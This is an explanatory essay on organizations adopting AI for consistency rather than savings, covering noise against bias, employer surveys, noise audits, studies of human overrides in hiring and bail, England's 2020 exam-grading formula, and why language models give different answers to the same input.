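# When organizations adopt AI for consistency rather than savings, and what that means for oversight

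## What it means to adopt AI for consistency, and how common it is

Organizations make many similar decisions, such as which insurance claims to pay or which tax returns to examine more closely. Until recently, employees made nearly all of them. Now many employers give part of the work to older programs that apply fixed rules or to artificial intelligence (AI), software that uses patterns in data to predict, classify or write. The most obvious motive is to save money, since a program usually costs less per decision than an employee.

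Some employers instead adopt AI to correct faults in how people make decisions. Two claims handlers may settle on different sums for the same file, and one handler may settle on a different sum on Friday than on Monday. Their estimates may be too rough for the purpose, or they may write down too little for anyone to work out later why a claim failed. An employer who automates to correct such faults is adopting AI for consistency, even if the new arrangement costs as much as the old one.

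A firm can buy the same AI system to save money or to make its decisions more consistent. Even a system bought only to cut wages will probably treat similar cases more alike than the staff did. The firm's motive may affect how it runs the system afterwards, particularly how many people it keeps to check the results and what it asks them to look for.

### Consistency, accuracy and the words around them

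Consistency means giving the same answer to the same case, and similar answers to similar cases. Accuracy is how close the answers are to the correct ones. A system can be consistent without being accurate, like a kitchen scale that always reads 30 grams heavy.

Consistency is also easier to measure than accuracy. A manager can measure consistency by giving the same file to several people and comparing their answers, which is called a noise audit. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct answer, which takes a day for a weather forecast but may never be possible for the proper size of a fine. An organization can therefore often prove that a new system is more consistent than its staff but only guess that it is more accurate, and it may be tempted to treat proof of consistency as proof of accuracy.

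Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Harmless differences, such as how two doctors phrase a letter, don't count. Systematic error goes in the same direction every time, or recurs whenever the same kind of case comes up. Statisticians call its average "bias", though outside statistics the word mostly means prejudice. Removing noise makes an organization consistent by definition, but leaves its systematic error unchanged.

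Reliability is how rarely a system fails in use. A program that never crashes or loses a file is reliable, even if its answers are poor. Psychologists who design tests use the word for something closer to consistency, and managers use it for both, so when a manager ticks "reliability" on a questionnaire, it can be unclear which meaning they had in mind.

A decision process is auditable if it leaves a record that lets someone later reconstruct and examine its decisions. Employers often want both auditability and consistency, but a process can have either without the other. A clerk can give full written reasons for very uneven decisions, and a program that keeps no logs can still decide consistently. Even when there is a record, someone has to read it before it can help correct anything.

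Case review means that a person examines an individual output, before or after it takes effect. If the reviewer replaces the system's answer with another, that is an override. Oversight is everything an organization does to find and correct a system's errors, including case review, sampling, monitoring, appeals and audits. An escaped error is one that passes all these checks and takes effect. Less human review does not automatically mean less oversight. A firm can abolish case review and still improve its oversight, for instance by testing a random sample of outputs against correct answers. A firm that has a person review every case can still have very little oversight if the reviewer approves everything.

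### Fewer large errors, a larger total

A simple formula connects noise and systematic error. Take the error in each case, meaning the answer given minus the correct answer. Square the errors and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, in which one error of 10 weighs as much as a hundred errors of 1. It splits exactly in two:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance

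Variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The formula holds because each error can be written as b + d, where b is the average error and d is the difference between that error and the average. The square is b² + 2bd + d². When we average this over all the cases, b² stays the same, 2bd disappears because the d's average to zero, and the average of d² is the variance.

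Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claims to settle. Its staff overpay by 2 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A model overpays by 6 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Average error | Standard deviation | Mean squared error | Payments wrong by more than 10 dollars | Net overpayment, 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | +2 | 10 | 4 + 100 = 104 | about 3,270 | 20,000 dollars |
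| Model | +6 | 1 | 36 + 1 = 37 | probably none | 60,000 dollars |

(The count of payments wrong by more than 10 dollars assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.) The model performs much better than the staff by the standard measure, but it costs the office three times as much in overpayments because the staff's errors partly cancel. About 42% of the staff's payments are too low, which offsets more than half of what they overpay elsewhere, while almost all of the model's payments are too high.

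The total matters more to the treasury, but a claimant who receives 15 dollars too little isn't helped by someone else receiving 15 too much. For that claimant, the model is an improvement because it makes fewer large errors. On the same bell-curve assumption, and if the model's errors are independent of the staff's, it comes closer to the correct sum than the staff do in only about 56% of cases.

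Supervisors tend to notice large errors, though. A supervisor who could spot every payment more than 10 dollars off would find thousands by the staff and most likely none by the model, so waiting for odd-looking cases would almost never reveal the model's error. Comparing a handful of random payments with the correct sums would reveal the model's average error of +6 dollars almost at once, while it would take about 100 payments to distinguish the staff's average error of +2 dollars from chance. The office could then fix the model's error with a single correction, but no such correction exists for the scatter in the staff's payments.

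Systematic errors that cancel out across groups end up in the variance term, which can be misleading. Suppose the model overpays every city claimant by 6 dollars and underpays every rural claimant by 6, with 5,000 of each and the same small scatter as before. The average error is now zero, the variance is 37 and the mean squared error is still 37. The total paid is almost exactly right, but the rural claimants together are short 30,000 dollars. That variance could contain little noise in the sense above, since the same rural claimant would lose about 6 dollars on every run. The office will find the error only if someone thinks to compute the average error separately for city and rural claimants.

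### How often employers say they want quality

No large survey of employers appears to have offered "consistency" as a reason for adopting AI. The closest option on most lists is quality, which employers often choose.

The largest set of answers comes from the US Annual Business Survey, which the Census Bureau sent to more than 300,000 firms in 2019. Firms that had used AI during 2016–18 chose their reasons from a list of six. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Motivation for artificial intelligence technology adoption and utilization*, 49.4% of them chose improving the quality or reliability of processes or methods, followed by upgrading outdated processes (37.1%) and automating tasks performed by labour (27.6%). The gap between quality and automation was wider in finance and insurance (56.0% against 28.8%), wider still in health care services (55.8%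 against 25.7%), and smaller in legal services (39.4% against 29.6%). In health care services, 21.7% also chose adopting standards and accreditation, nearly twice the share among all companies.

Companies could tick several boxes, and the percentages add up to 168, so the average company gave about 1.7 reasons. If every company that ticked automation also ticked quality, 21.8% (49.4 minus 27.6) ticked quality but not automation. If no company ticked both, that share rises to 49.4%. So between about a fifth and a half of AI-using companies said they wanted better processes but did not say they wanted to automate labour.

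A count of companies gives a small shop the same weight as a national bank, so Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Automation and the Workforce*, also weighted the answers by employment. Only 3.2% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 12.6% of workers. Weighted this way, the share of AI users citing automation doubles to 54%. The share citing quality also rises, to between 68% and 80% across the five technologies in the survey (AI, robotics, dedicated equipment, specialized software and cloud computing), and quality is the most common motive. Some firms cited quality or upgrading but neither automation nor new products. Among AI users, this group was smaller than the group citing automation. Large employers, who make most of the decisions that matter here, evidently tend to want both better processes and less labour.

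These were early adopters, and their AI mostly did not generate text. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US firms were using AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

For the newer users, the best European source is a European Central Bank survey of December 2025, in which 3,268 firms gave their two main reasons for using AI. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, report 33% for improving core processes, 28% for improving non-core processes and 15% for reducing personnel costs, with lower shares for research and new products. Each firm could name two reasons, but the five shares add up to 99%, so they appear to be shares of answers rather than of firms. If so, the proportion of firms naming each reason could be nearly twice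 as high. A bigger problem is that the questionnaire described an improved process as one with better "quality or efficiency", so a firm that settles the same claims in half the hours could truthfully choose that answer. The sample also excludes financial firms, such as banks and insurers.

American executives give a similar ranking. In *How Might AI Change the Workplace*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 executives, mostly finance chiefs, to rate each motive for investing in AI from 0 to 4. They rated production efficiency and labour productivity near the top, and cutting labour or other costs lower. However, labour productivity is output per worker, so a firm can raise it by employing fewer workers. The executives reported that AI had a negligible effect on headcount in 2025, which supports taking them at their word.

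### Why the answers are hard to read

When an executive says "quality", it may be because quality is the more presentable answer. The Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* includes a warning that respondents may be averse to reporting job cuts even in a confidential survey. The same reluctance would steer them away from "automate tasks performed by labor" and towards the box about quality. It cannot be overwhelming, though. In the Richmond Fed's *U.S. Companies Ramp Up Automation and AI as Inflation Persists* (2024), 47% of the companies that had recently automated gave reducing labour costs as a purpose and 33% gave substituting for workers, against 58% for product quality. (That question covered automation of every kind; 37% of these companies had implemented AI.)

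Answers also vary with the question or the year. The Richmond Fed's figures come from the CFO Survey, which it runs with Duke University and the Atlanta Fed. Employee Benefit News' *Most employers are adopting automation to save money* covers what appears to be another round of the same survey, in which saving money "dwarfed all other reasons given". If two rounds with similar respondents can differ this much, a ten-point gap within either one is weak evidence.

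The answers a survey offers matter at least as much. In a 2025 survey of compliance departments by the law firm White & Case, 73% of the 168 respondents who used AI cited time savings, 71% cited cost savings, 64% said it freed compliance staff for other work, and 48% cited guidance from regulators. The chart of answers has no entry for quality, consistency or records, though one might expect even treatment and good records to count for a lot in compliance. The figures therefore show that time and money weigh heavily with compliance departments, but they don't contradict the evidence above, because they don't measure how much consistency matters.

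Few studies of AI in firms record what the AI is for. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 recent studies and found only four that do. The correct count may be five, because the review marks the survey by Baslandze and colleagues as recording no objectives, though they did ask about motives.

Castellacci's own remedy is a typology that classifies each AI application separately, since one firm may run dozens for different purposes. It sorts applications into 36 types by whether the use is new to the market, whether the organization built or bought the system, which of three objectives it serves and which of three kinds of technology it involves. The objectives are efficiency, market (reaching and serving customers or citizens) and search (research and innovation). The efficiency category is a problem for studying consistency because it combines automation,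 cost reduction and the quality of internal decisions. It includes both a device at the US Veterans Health Administration that warns clinicians of a likely drop in blood pressure during surgery and a coding assistant that an Interior Department bureau adopted to cope with its workload after staff reductions. Castellacci puts a Social Security Administration system that identifies disability hearings likely to end in the claimant's favour under "market", because the service is for the public, although the system's official record lists consistency among its benefits.

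The examples come from three inventories. The US federal government's list for 2025 has 3,611 applications, of which Castellacci could classify 1,140, and 72% of those fell under efficiency. Castellacci inferred the objective from the topic heading in each record, so everything under "Law Enforcement" or "Human Resources" counted as efficiency, whatever the agency's actual reason. A British register of algorithmic tools had 141 records in August 2026, too few in Castellacci's view for percentages. The World Economic Forum's collection, with 33 coded cases, is a showcase of successes. In one case with mixed motives, a Japanese hospital group, Genshukai, brought in AI agents to enforce standards for medical records, among other tasks. The reported results include an end to fee refunds over compliance faults, about 400 staff hours freed each month and a 10% rise in revenue, and the group could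 truthfully give any of these as its motive.

Classifications designed around jobs have the same gap. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya et al., 2026) distinguishes automation driven by cost, by new capability and by safety. It mentions quality only as a reason for reversing automation that went too far. Its example of cheap, cost-driven AI includes Hyundai's factory near Chennai, where automated scanning checks vehicle bodies during assembly. At group level, Hyundai and Kia now measure about 1,000 points on every body with optical scanners instead of manual inspection. A manufacturer might well want scanners because they measure consistently, but the label "cost-driven" doesn't allow for that motive.

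Another reason for caution is that a firm's stated motive only loosely predicts later results. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared motives from the Annual Business Survey with later industry data on output, inputs and productivity, and found some links. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of their work, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, says that they often found no clear connection between adoption and the original motive, and that the data were not detailed enough to show whether firms had got what they wanted. Still, a fuller paper by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found that productivity gains were most closely associated with wanting new products and better customer service, and less with wanting lower costs.

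Better figures may be slow to arrive. Grundy and Breaux (2026), in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, describe the Census Bureau's latest AI questions, which cover 15 business functions, training, changes to workflow and why a business does not use AI, but they mention no question about why a business chooses to use it.

On this evidence, employers very commonly give quality as a reason for adopting AI, often more than any other reason when it is one of the options listed. They usually want to save labour too. Consistency is part of what they mean by quality, but how large a part is unknown. Probably only a minority want consistent decisions regardless of cost. Even when it is mixed with other motives, though, the wish for consistency may affect how an employer treats the system once it is running.

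This raises the question of whether systems adopted for consistency get more or less human review than systems adopted to save money. There are arguments for both. An owner who wants consistency can keep reviewers whom an owner seeking savings would have to cut, but has a reason to distrust their overrides, since each one brings back the human variation the system was supposed to remove. Reviewers may also watch a steady system less closely as they come to depend on it, which psychologists call automation complacency.

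When decisions are uniform, an error that affects all of them can go unnoticed. The benefits office might pay 6 dollars too much on every claim for years, because no payment would look odd beside the others. If other offices used the same model, or models with the same fault (a monoculture), comparing payments with theirs would not reveal the error either.

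## The argument for replacing variable human judgement

The case for limiting human review of a system adopted for consistency has five steps:

1. Like cases deserve like treatment.
2. Human experts differ widely on the same case.
3. A fixed rule removes that variation without adding as much systematic error.
4. When people override the rule, they make decisions less accurate on average.
5. So people should review the rule's decisions only rarely.

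A poor organization and one with unlimited money for reviewers would have equal reason to accept this argument. Most of the evidence for it comes from formulas, questionnaires and points systems that are older and simpler than today's AI.

### Which cases are alike

The principle that like cases deserve like treatment goes back to Aristotle, and few people reject it. Uneven decisions are unfair to people whose cases go to a harsher official, and they can also be expensive. Overpayments and underpayments partly cancelled out in the benefits office described earlier, but an insurer's pricing errors add up, because a quote that is too high loses the customer and one that is too low loses money on claims. A senior executive at one insurer put the yearly cost of uneven pricing in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review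 of the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

Deciding which cases are alike is difficult. No two are identical, so someone has to choose which differences matter. When people decide case by case, each person makes that choice every time, often differently, whereas a rule's designers make it once for everybody. If the designers leave out a difference that matters, the rule will treat unlike cases alike every time.

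### How far experts disagree

The evidence that experts disagree comes largely from noise audits, in which several people judge the same file. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes one at an investment firm. The firm's leaders gave all their analysts the same write-up of a company, with its profit-and-loss and cash-flow statements. The analysts in theory used the same methods, but any two of their valuations differed by 44% on average.

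Participants in an audit have to answer separately, because in an ordinary meeting the first speaker sways the others, especially if that speaker is the boss, and the disagreement never comes out. Even with separate answers, an audit can't show whose valuation was closer to the truth.

The usual measure of variation in judgement is the difference between two randomly chosen people's answers, divided by the average of the two. If one underwriter quotes 10,000 dollars for a policy and another quotes 17,600, the difference is 7,600, the average is 13,800 and the result is 55%. *Noise* describes an audit of an insurance company in which that was the median difference between underwriters, according to strategy+business. Among the company's claims adjusters it was 43%. *Noise* also reports that when 828 senior executives in various industries were asked how much variation they expected in expert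 judgements, their median answer was 10%, which would put the second quote at about 11,050 dollars.

In a talk quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman rounded the underwriting figure to 50% and concluded that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" in assessing risk. That conclusion goes too far, because the figure measures only how much two people differ on one policy. To judge whether their assessments are useful, we would also need to know how much the policies differ from each other. If fair premiums ranged from $1,000 to $1 million, underwriters who disagreed by half would still separate small risks from large ones quite well.

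*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports the best-known audit of judges. In late 1979, researchers interviewed 264 US federal judges in their chambers. Each judge sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders, half of them bank robbers and half fraudsters. A card gave seven facts about each case, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime, and the researchers combined these so that they could separate the effect of each. They attributed to the judge any variation in sentences that the facts on the card did not explain.

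Sibony and Sunstein report in *Noise* that the average sentence was seven years and that two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. (UBS's account of Kahneman's views gives the difference as four years and the number of judges as 208.) Clancy and colleagues warned against reading such figures as precise measures of disparity in real sentences. A real case file contains more than seven facts, and judges might disagree less if they had the additional facts.

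*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) used an exam for people about to become judges in Poland. All 232 candidates read the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to write a sentence and justify it, knowing that their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison term, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. The prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. Neither thin information nor lack of effort can explain this spread, though the candidates were beginners and experienced judges might agree more.

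Sibony and Sunstein say that in many settings the largest source of noise is that people rank cases differently. A judge who is severe on average may be lenient with one sort of offender. They call this pattern noise, as distinct from level noise (differences in average severity) and occasion noise (one person varying from day to day). BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a study of panels in Norway, Brazil and the US, where several judges decide the same case. The usual assumption that the stricter of two judges is stricter in every case failed up to half the time. A court could correct for level noise fairly easily by measuring each judge's average and adjusting for it, but that would not remove pattern noise, so a common rule becomes more attractive.

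Professionals rarely discover these differences by themselves. Sibony points out in WBUR's *How To Cut Through The 'Noise' That Hinders Human Judgment* (2021) that a judge never hears what sentence a colleague would have given the same defendant. On the whole, the claim that experts differ widely on the same case is well supported, but the size of the gap varies a lot by profession, and the famous numbers come from a few audits.

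### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the case for fixed rules in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compares clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts about a person and forms a view, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines the facts the same way every time. Meehl reviewed the roughly twenty comparisons then available, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole, and found that the formula did at least as well as the expert in nearly all of them.

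Later reviews drew on far more studies. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* covered 136 and reached the same conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports that no more than 5% of studies favoured experts.

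In more than half of the studies, the formula was not substantially more accurate than human judgement. That would disappoint someone who wanted only accuracy, but an organization that wants consistency can benefit even if the formula makes about as many mistakes as its staff, because the formula treats everyone the same way.

People are good at gathering information and less good at combining it. Even a crude formula can combine it well because it gives a fact the same weight on Friday as on Monday. An interviewer's rating of a candidate can still be a useful input to that formula. This evidence therefore supports moving people to an earlier stage, where they collect the facts, at least as much as it supports removing them.

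Researchers can compare experts with formulas only where the outcome eventually becomes known, which limits the argument. No outcome shows the proper length of a prison sentence, for example, so the claim that a rule adds little systematic error there remains a guess.

The other limit is that these are averages over all cases. A formula can be 10% more accurate overall and still go wrong in the same direction for one group of people, particularly if its designers built it from past decisions that were themselves prejudiced. Kahneman and Sibony concede this in McKinsey Quarterly. They answer that organizations should make sure their algorithms are not biased, and should not reject all algorithms because some are. It's a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument conditional. In terms of the error formula given earlier, the swap pays only if the variance it removes is larger than the squared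 average error it adds, and somebody has to measure both. (Kahneman and Sibony also assume that the same input always produces the same output, which is true of a formula but less obviously true of current AI systems.)

The US federal courts have tried to make human judges more consistent. A 1984 law created a commission to write sentencing guidelines that judges had to follow, and sentences became much more uniform. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and the disparity doubled, according to strategy+business. Letting people depart from a rule seems to bring the variation back, but the doubling doesn't establish whether the more varied sentences were worse.

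### What happens when people overrule the rule

The studies in Meehl's tradition mostly compare an expert working alone with a formula working alone. A person who overrides a system, by contrast, has seen its answer and may know something it doesn't include. People could do worse than the formula in every comparison and still improve on its results by overriding it in the right cases.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) tested this at 15 firms hiring for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online questionnaire, and a statistical scoring system rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. Quitting was a major expense for the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training. The researchers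 therefore judged each hire mainly by how long the person stayed.

Locations adopted the test at different times, which allowed a before-and-after comparison, and people hired with it stayed about 25% longer. The researchers then looked at how often each of 445 managers went against the test, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went without a job. They calculated an exception rate by dividing the number of such exceptions by the largest number possible in that pool, and the average was 22%. Managers one standard deviation above that, or about 10 percentage points, hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less long. At locations one standard deviation above the average, the gain in tenure from testing fell from about 26% to 9%.

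Those managers may have seen that their green applicants were weak that month. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by following green applicants whom a manager passed over and later hired. These applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than red applicants hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. The exceptions also did not produce more work per hour in the six firms that recorded it.

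The data include hires but not job offers, which is a weak spot because a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks like one who ignored the test. The result held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this mistake is less likely. Still, no firm in the study forbade exceptions. The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, and the best policy might well be to cap exceptions rather than ban them.

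The evidence from bail courts is stronger, but it poses problems for both sides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, and by law could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence. A points system, simpler than most of what we now call AI, rated both risks from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new offences. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

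Some judges prefer to release more people than the tool's designers did, and the researchers didn't want to count that as a mistake, so they held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those defendants' misconduct with the misconduct that would have occurred if the judge had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The judge had detained some of those low scorers, and nobody can observe what a detained person would have done outside. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so judges saw similar mixes of defendants, and some released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers could therefore estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved by plotting misconduct against release rates across judges and extending the line to 100%.

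At the same release rates, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the score, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. If the city had released every defendant, the misconduct rate among those released would have been 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% under the judges' decisions.

On average, the judges did somewhat worse than random, but this is less damning than it sounds because the tool was only about one percentage point better than random. Releasing the low-risk group the tool recommended, just over 80% of defendants, would have led to misconduct in an estimated 13.8% of cases, compared with 14.7% for a random group of the same size.

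The remaining 10% of judges beat the score, and not just by luck, since judges who did badly relative to the score in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too. The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, none of which the tool included, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities in their decisions.

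The estimates for individual judges are too rough to identify these judges reliably, so it would be hard to let only them override, though that would be attractive. The 10% estimate also has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth.

The judges also had little opportunity to learn anything useful. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. Angelova and colleagues show that overrides made this way did harm on average. A reviewer who had an hour and could phone people for information might do better.

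### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the most famous objection to following the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data used to build it, and its consistency does not make up for that omission.

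Meehl did not think this gave experts a general licence to override. A broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on going out is nearly certain. Most of the special circumstances that experts notice are harder to verify, and their effects are less certain. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to make exceptions find too many, and are wrong more often than right when they make them.

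The bail study supports this. The report each judge saw included serious warnings that the score left out, such as evidence that a defendant had threatened a victim. The weaker judges gave these too little weight, and gave too much to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else a judge had released had been arrested for a serious violent crime. This led to no detectable drop in misconduct.

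However, averages like these can't answer the objection, because broken legs are rare. If one case in a thousand contains a decisive fact, a reviewer who catches every such case improves the overall result by at most 0.1 percentage points. The bail study couldn't detect an effect that small, because the standard error on its 2.4-point figure is 0.5 points. Yet the reviewer's catch might decide whether the person in that one case goes home or to jail. A study can therefore show that overrides do harm on average without settling whether a few of them are indispensable.

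Defenders of the rule have a good practical answer, which is to allow overrides only for verifiable facts on a set list. In the bail city's version of this, a pretrial officer could recommend departing from the tool in specific situations, with a supervisor's approval, before a case reached the judge. Officers did so in about 8% of cases. But nearly all of these recommendations were for detention, so the process rarely helped defendants who had an unusual reason to be released. A list also can include only the exceptions that somebody thought of in advance.

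It is also unlikely to cover faults in the software. At a US child-protection hotline, a glitch caused a risk tool to show staff some wrong scores. Staff followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, although they couldn't see that the calculation had failed. They had the caller's account and the family's records, and could tell that some numbers didn't fit. In that office, staff with their own information were a safeguard that a rule against overriding would have removed.

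### England's exam grades in 2020

People designing a formula can leave out a relevant fact, such as a broken leg, because they didn't think of it, but the officials who designed a grading formula in England in 2020 deliberately left out the most relevant fact for the sake of consistency.

The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. A statistical formula, which did not use AI, then calculated how many of each grade a school should get. It relied mainly on the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors. Pupils received these grades in rank order. For large classes, the teacher's estimate of a pupil's grade had no effect.

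Nearly 40% of grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, were lower than the teachers' estimates. An outstanding pupil at a school that had not produced a top grade in years had very little chance of getting one. Officials withdrew the grades four days after publishing them and gave each pupil the teacher's estimate or the formula's grade, whichever was higher.

The formula met the standard Ofqual had set itself. It kept national results close to those of earlier years, so that a grade from 2020 would mean roughly what a grade from 2019 did. But two pupils who were equally good at physics could get different grades because of how other people at their schools had done in the past. This inconsistency mattered because pupils were using their grades to apply to university. Pupils in very small classes were also treated differently. They kept their teachers' estimates, which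 were usually more generous, and small classes were more common in private schools.

The formula's defenders reasonably replied that teachers' estimates were far higher overall than any previous year's results, and that some schools were more generous than others. Relying on those estimates would favour pupils with optimistic teachers over pupils with cautious ones, which is the unevenness that rules are meant to prevent. After the reversal, the share of A-level entries awarded one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to more than a third. Without exams, any way of awarding grades would have been unfair to some pupils.

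That's true, but it supports the formula only as a way to set a national total, and a good total is no evidence that any particular pupil's grade is right. More case review would have had limited value, because reviewers had no exam papers to consult either. They could still have caught pupils whose grades were far below everything else in their records. Pupils noticed such cases immediately because they knew their own work, but they could not appeal themselves, and their schools could appeal only on narrow grounds.

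### When less review is the right conclusion

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. A reviewer looks at every case and corrects half of the errors, leaving 100, but also changes 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which creates 294 new errors. The review has raised the total from 200 errors to 394, and the organization has also had to cover its cost.

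In general, if *p* is the share of decisions the system gets wrong, *h* the share of those that the reviewer puts right, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils, reviewing every case reduces the number of errors only if

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

With the figures above, review helps only if the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than about 1% of the correct decisions. This gets harder as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to overturn. The argument for rare review therefore gets stronger too, whatever reviewers cost.

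The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, though, which they may not be. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done more than about three times as much harm as each error they introduce, the same clumsy reviewer is worth having. That could easily be so where the system's rare failures are disastrous and the reviewer's mistakes are minor. Sending the reviewer only the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong also changes the result, because *p* is higher for those cases.

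The finding that overrides do harm also doesn't imply that people should seldom look at the decisions, because the harm comes from changing them. A reviewer who can report a suspicious decision but can't alter it without a second opinion reintroduces very little variation, and may still notice that a whole category of cases is going wrong. An employer who wants consistency therefore has good reason to restrict overrides, but much less reason to stop people from reading the decisions.

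An organization is right to review fewer cases if it has measured these quantities and found that its reviewers perform poorly, if the system's worst errors are tolerable or reversible, and if people with unusual cases have another way to be heard. It has to keep measuring, because *p* can change after the reviewers have gone. The firms with the hiring test came close to meeting these conditions, since they learned within months how long each hire stayed, although a rejected applicant probably never knew that a manager might have made an exception. The bail court met them only partly, because it could never see how the people it detained would have behaved if released. Ofqual couldn't meet them at all, because the exams that would have shown which grades were wrong had not taken place.

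## Whether AI systems are in fact consistent

The argument for limiting human review assumes that the system replacing people gives consistent answers. The points system in the bail courts does, since anyone who adds up the same facts gets the same score. Organizations now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to summarize files, mark exams and classify clients, but a language model can give different answers when it is given the same file twice.

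### Four kinds of consistency

People use "consistent" for at least four properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

| Property | What stays the same | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The answer, when the identical input goes in twice | Run each case several times and count the cases on which all runs agree |
| Stability under rewording | The answer, when the same facts arrive in other words or another layout | Rewrite each case without changing its substance and compare the answers |
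| Like treatment | The answer to two different cases that match in everything that should matter | Compare pairs of cases that differ only in irrelevant facts, such as a name |
| Stability across updates | The answer, after someone changes the model | Keep a fixed set of cases and rerun it after every change |

All four tests can be run without the correct answers, though testing for like treatment requires deciding which differences should matter. England's 2020 grading formula was perfectly repeatable but did not treat like pupils alike.

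A fixed classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories using the same weights for every case. It multiplies each fact by its weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. No step involves chance, so the classifier is repeatable. It also stays the same until someone replaces it, and if the facts arrive as numbers and ticked boxes, there is little to reword. Its design therefore more or less guarantees three of the four kinds of consistency, all except like treatment, while a language model can fall short on all four.

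### Why a language model may not repeat itself

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same text every time. It often doesn't, for reasons Horace He explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025).

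The inconsistency starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding the first 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

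Many programmers blamed the rest on parallel processing. A chip divides its additions among many small processors, called cores, and if it combined their results in the order they finished, that order would vary by chance. He shows that the routines that produce a language model's answers don't let the order depend on which core finishes first. In one test, a chip multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and got the same result every time.

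The number of other requests the server is handling varies. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can work through a complete sum in a fixed order. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the routine splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and then adds up the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, even though the numbers are the same. Customers can't see or control how busy the server is, so the resulting variation looks random to them.

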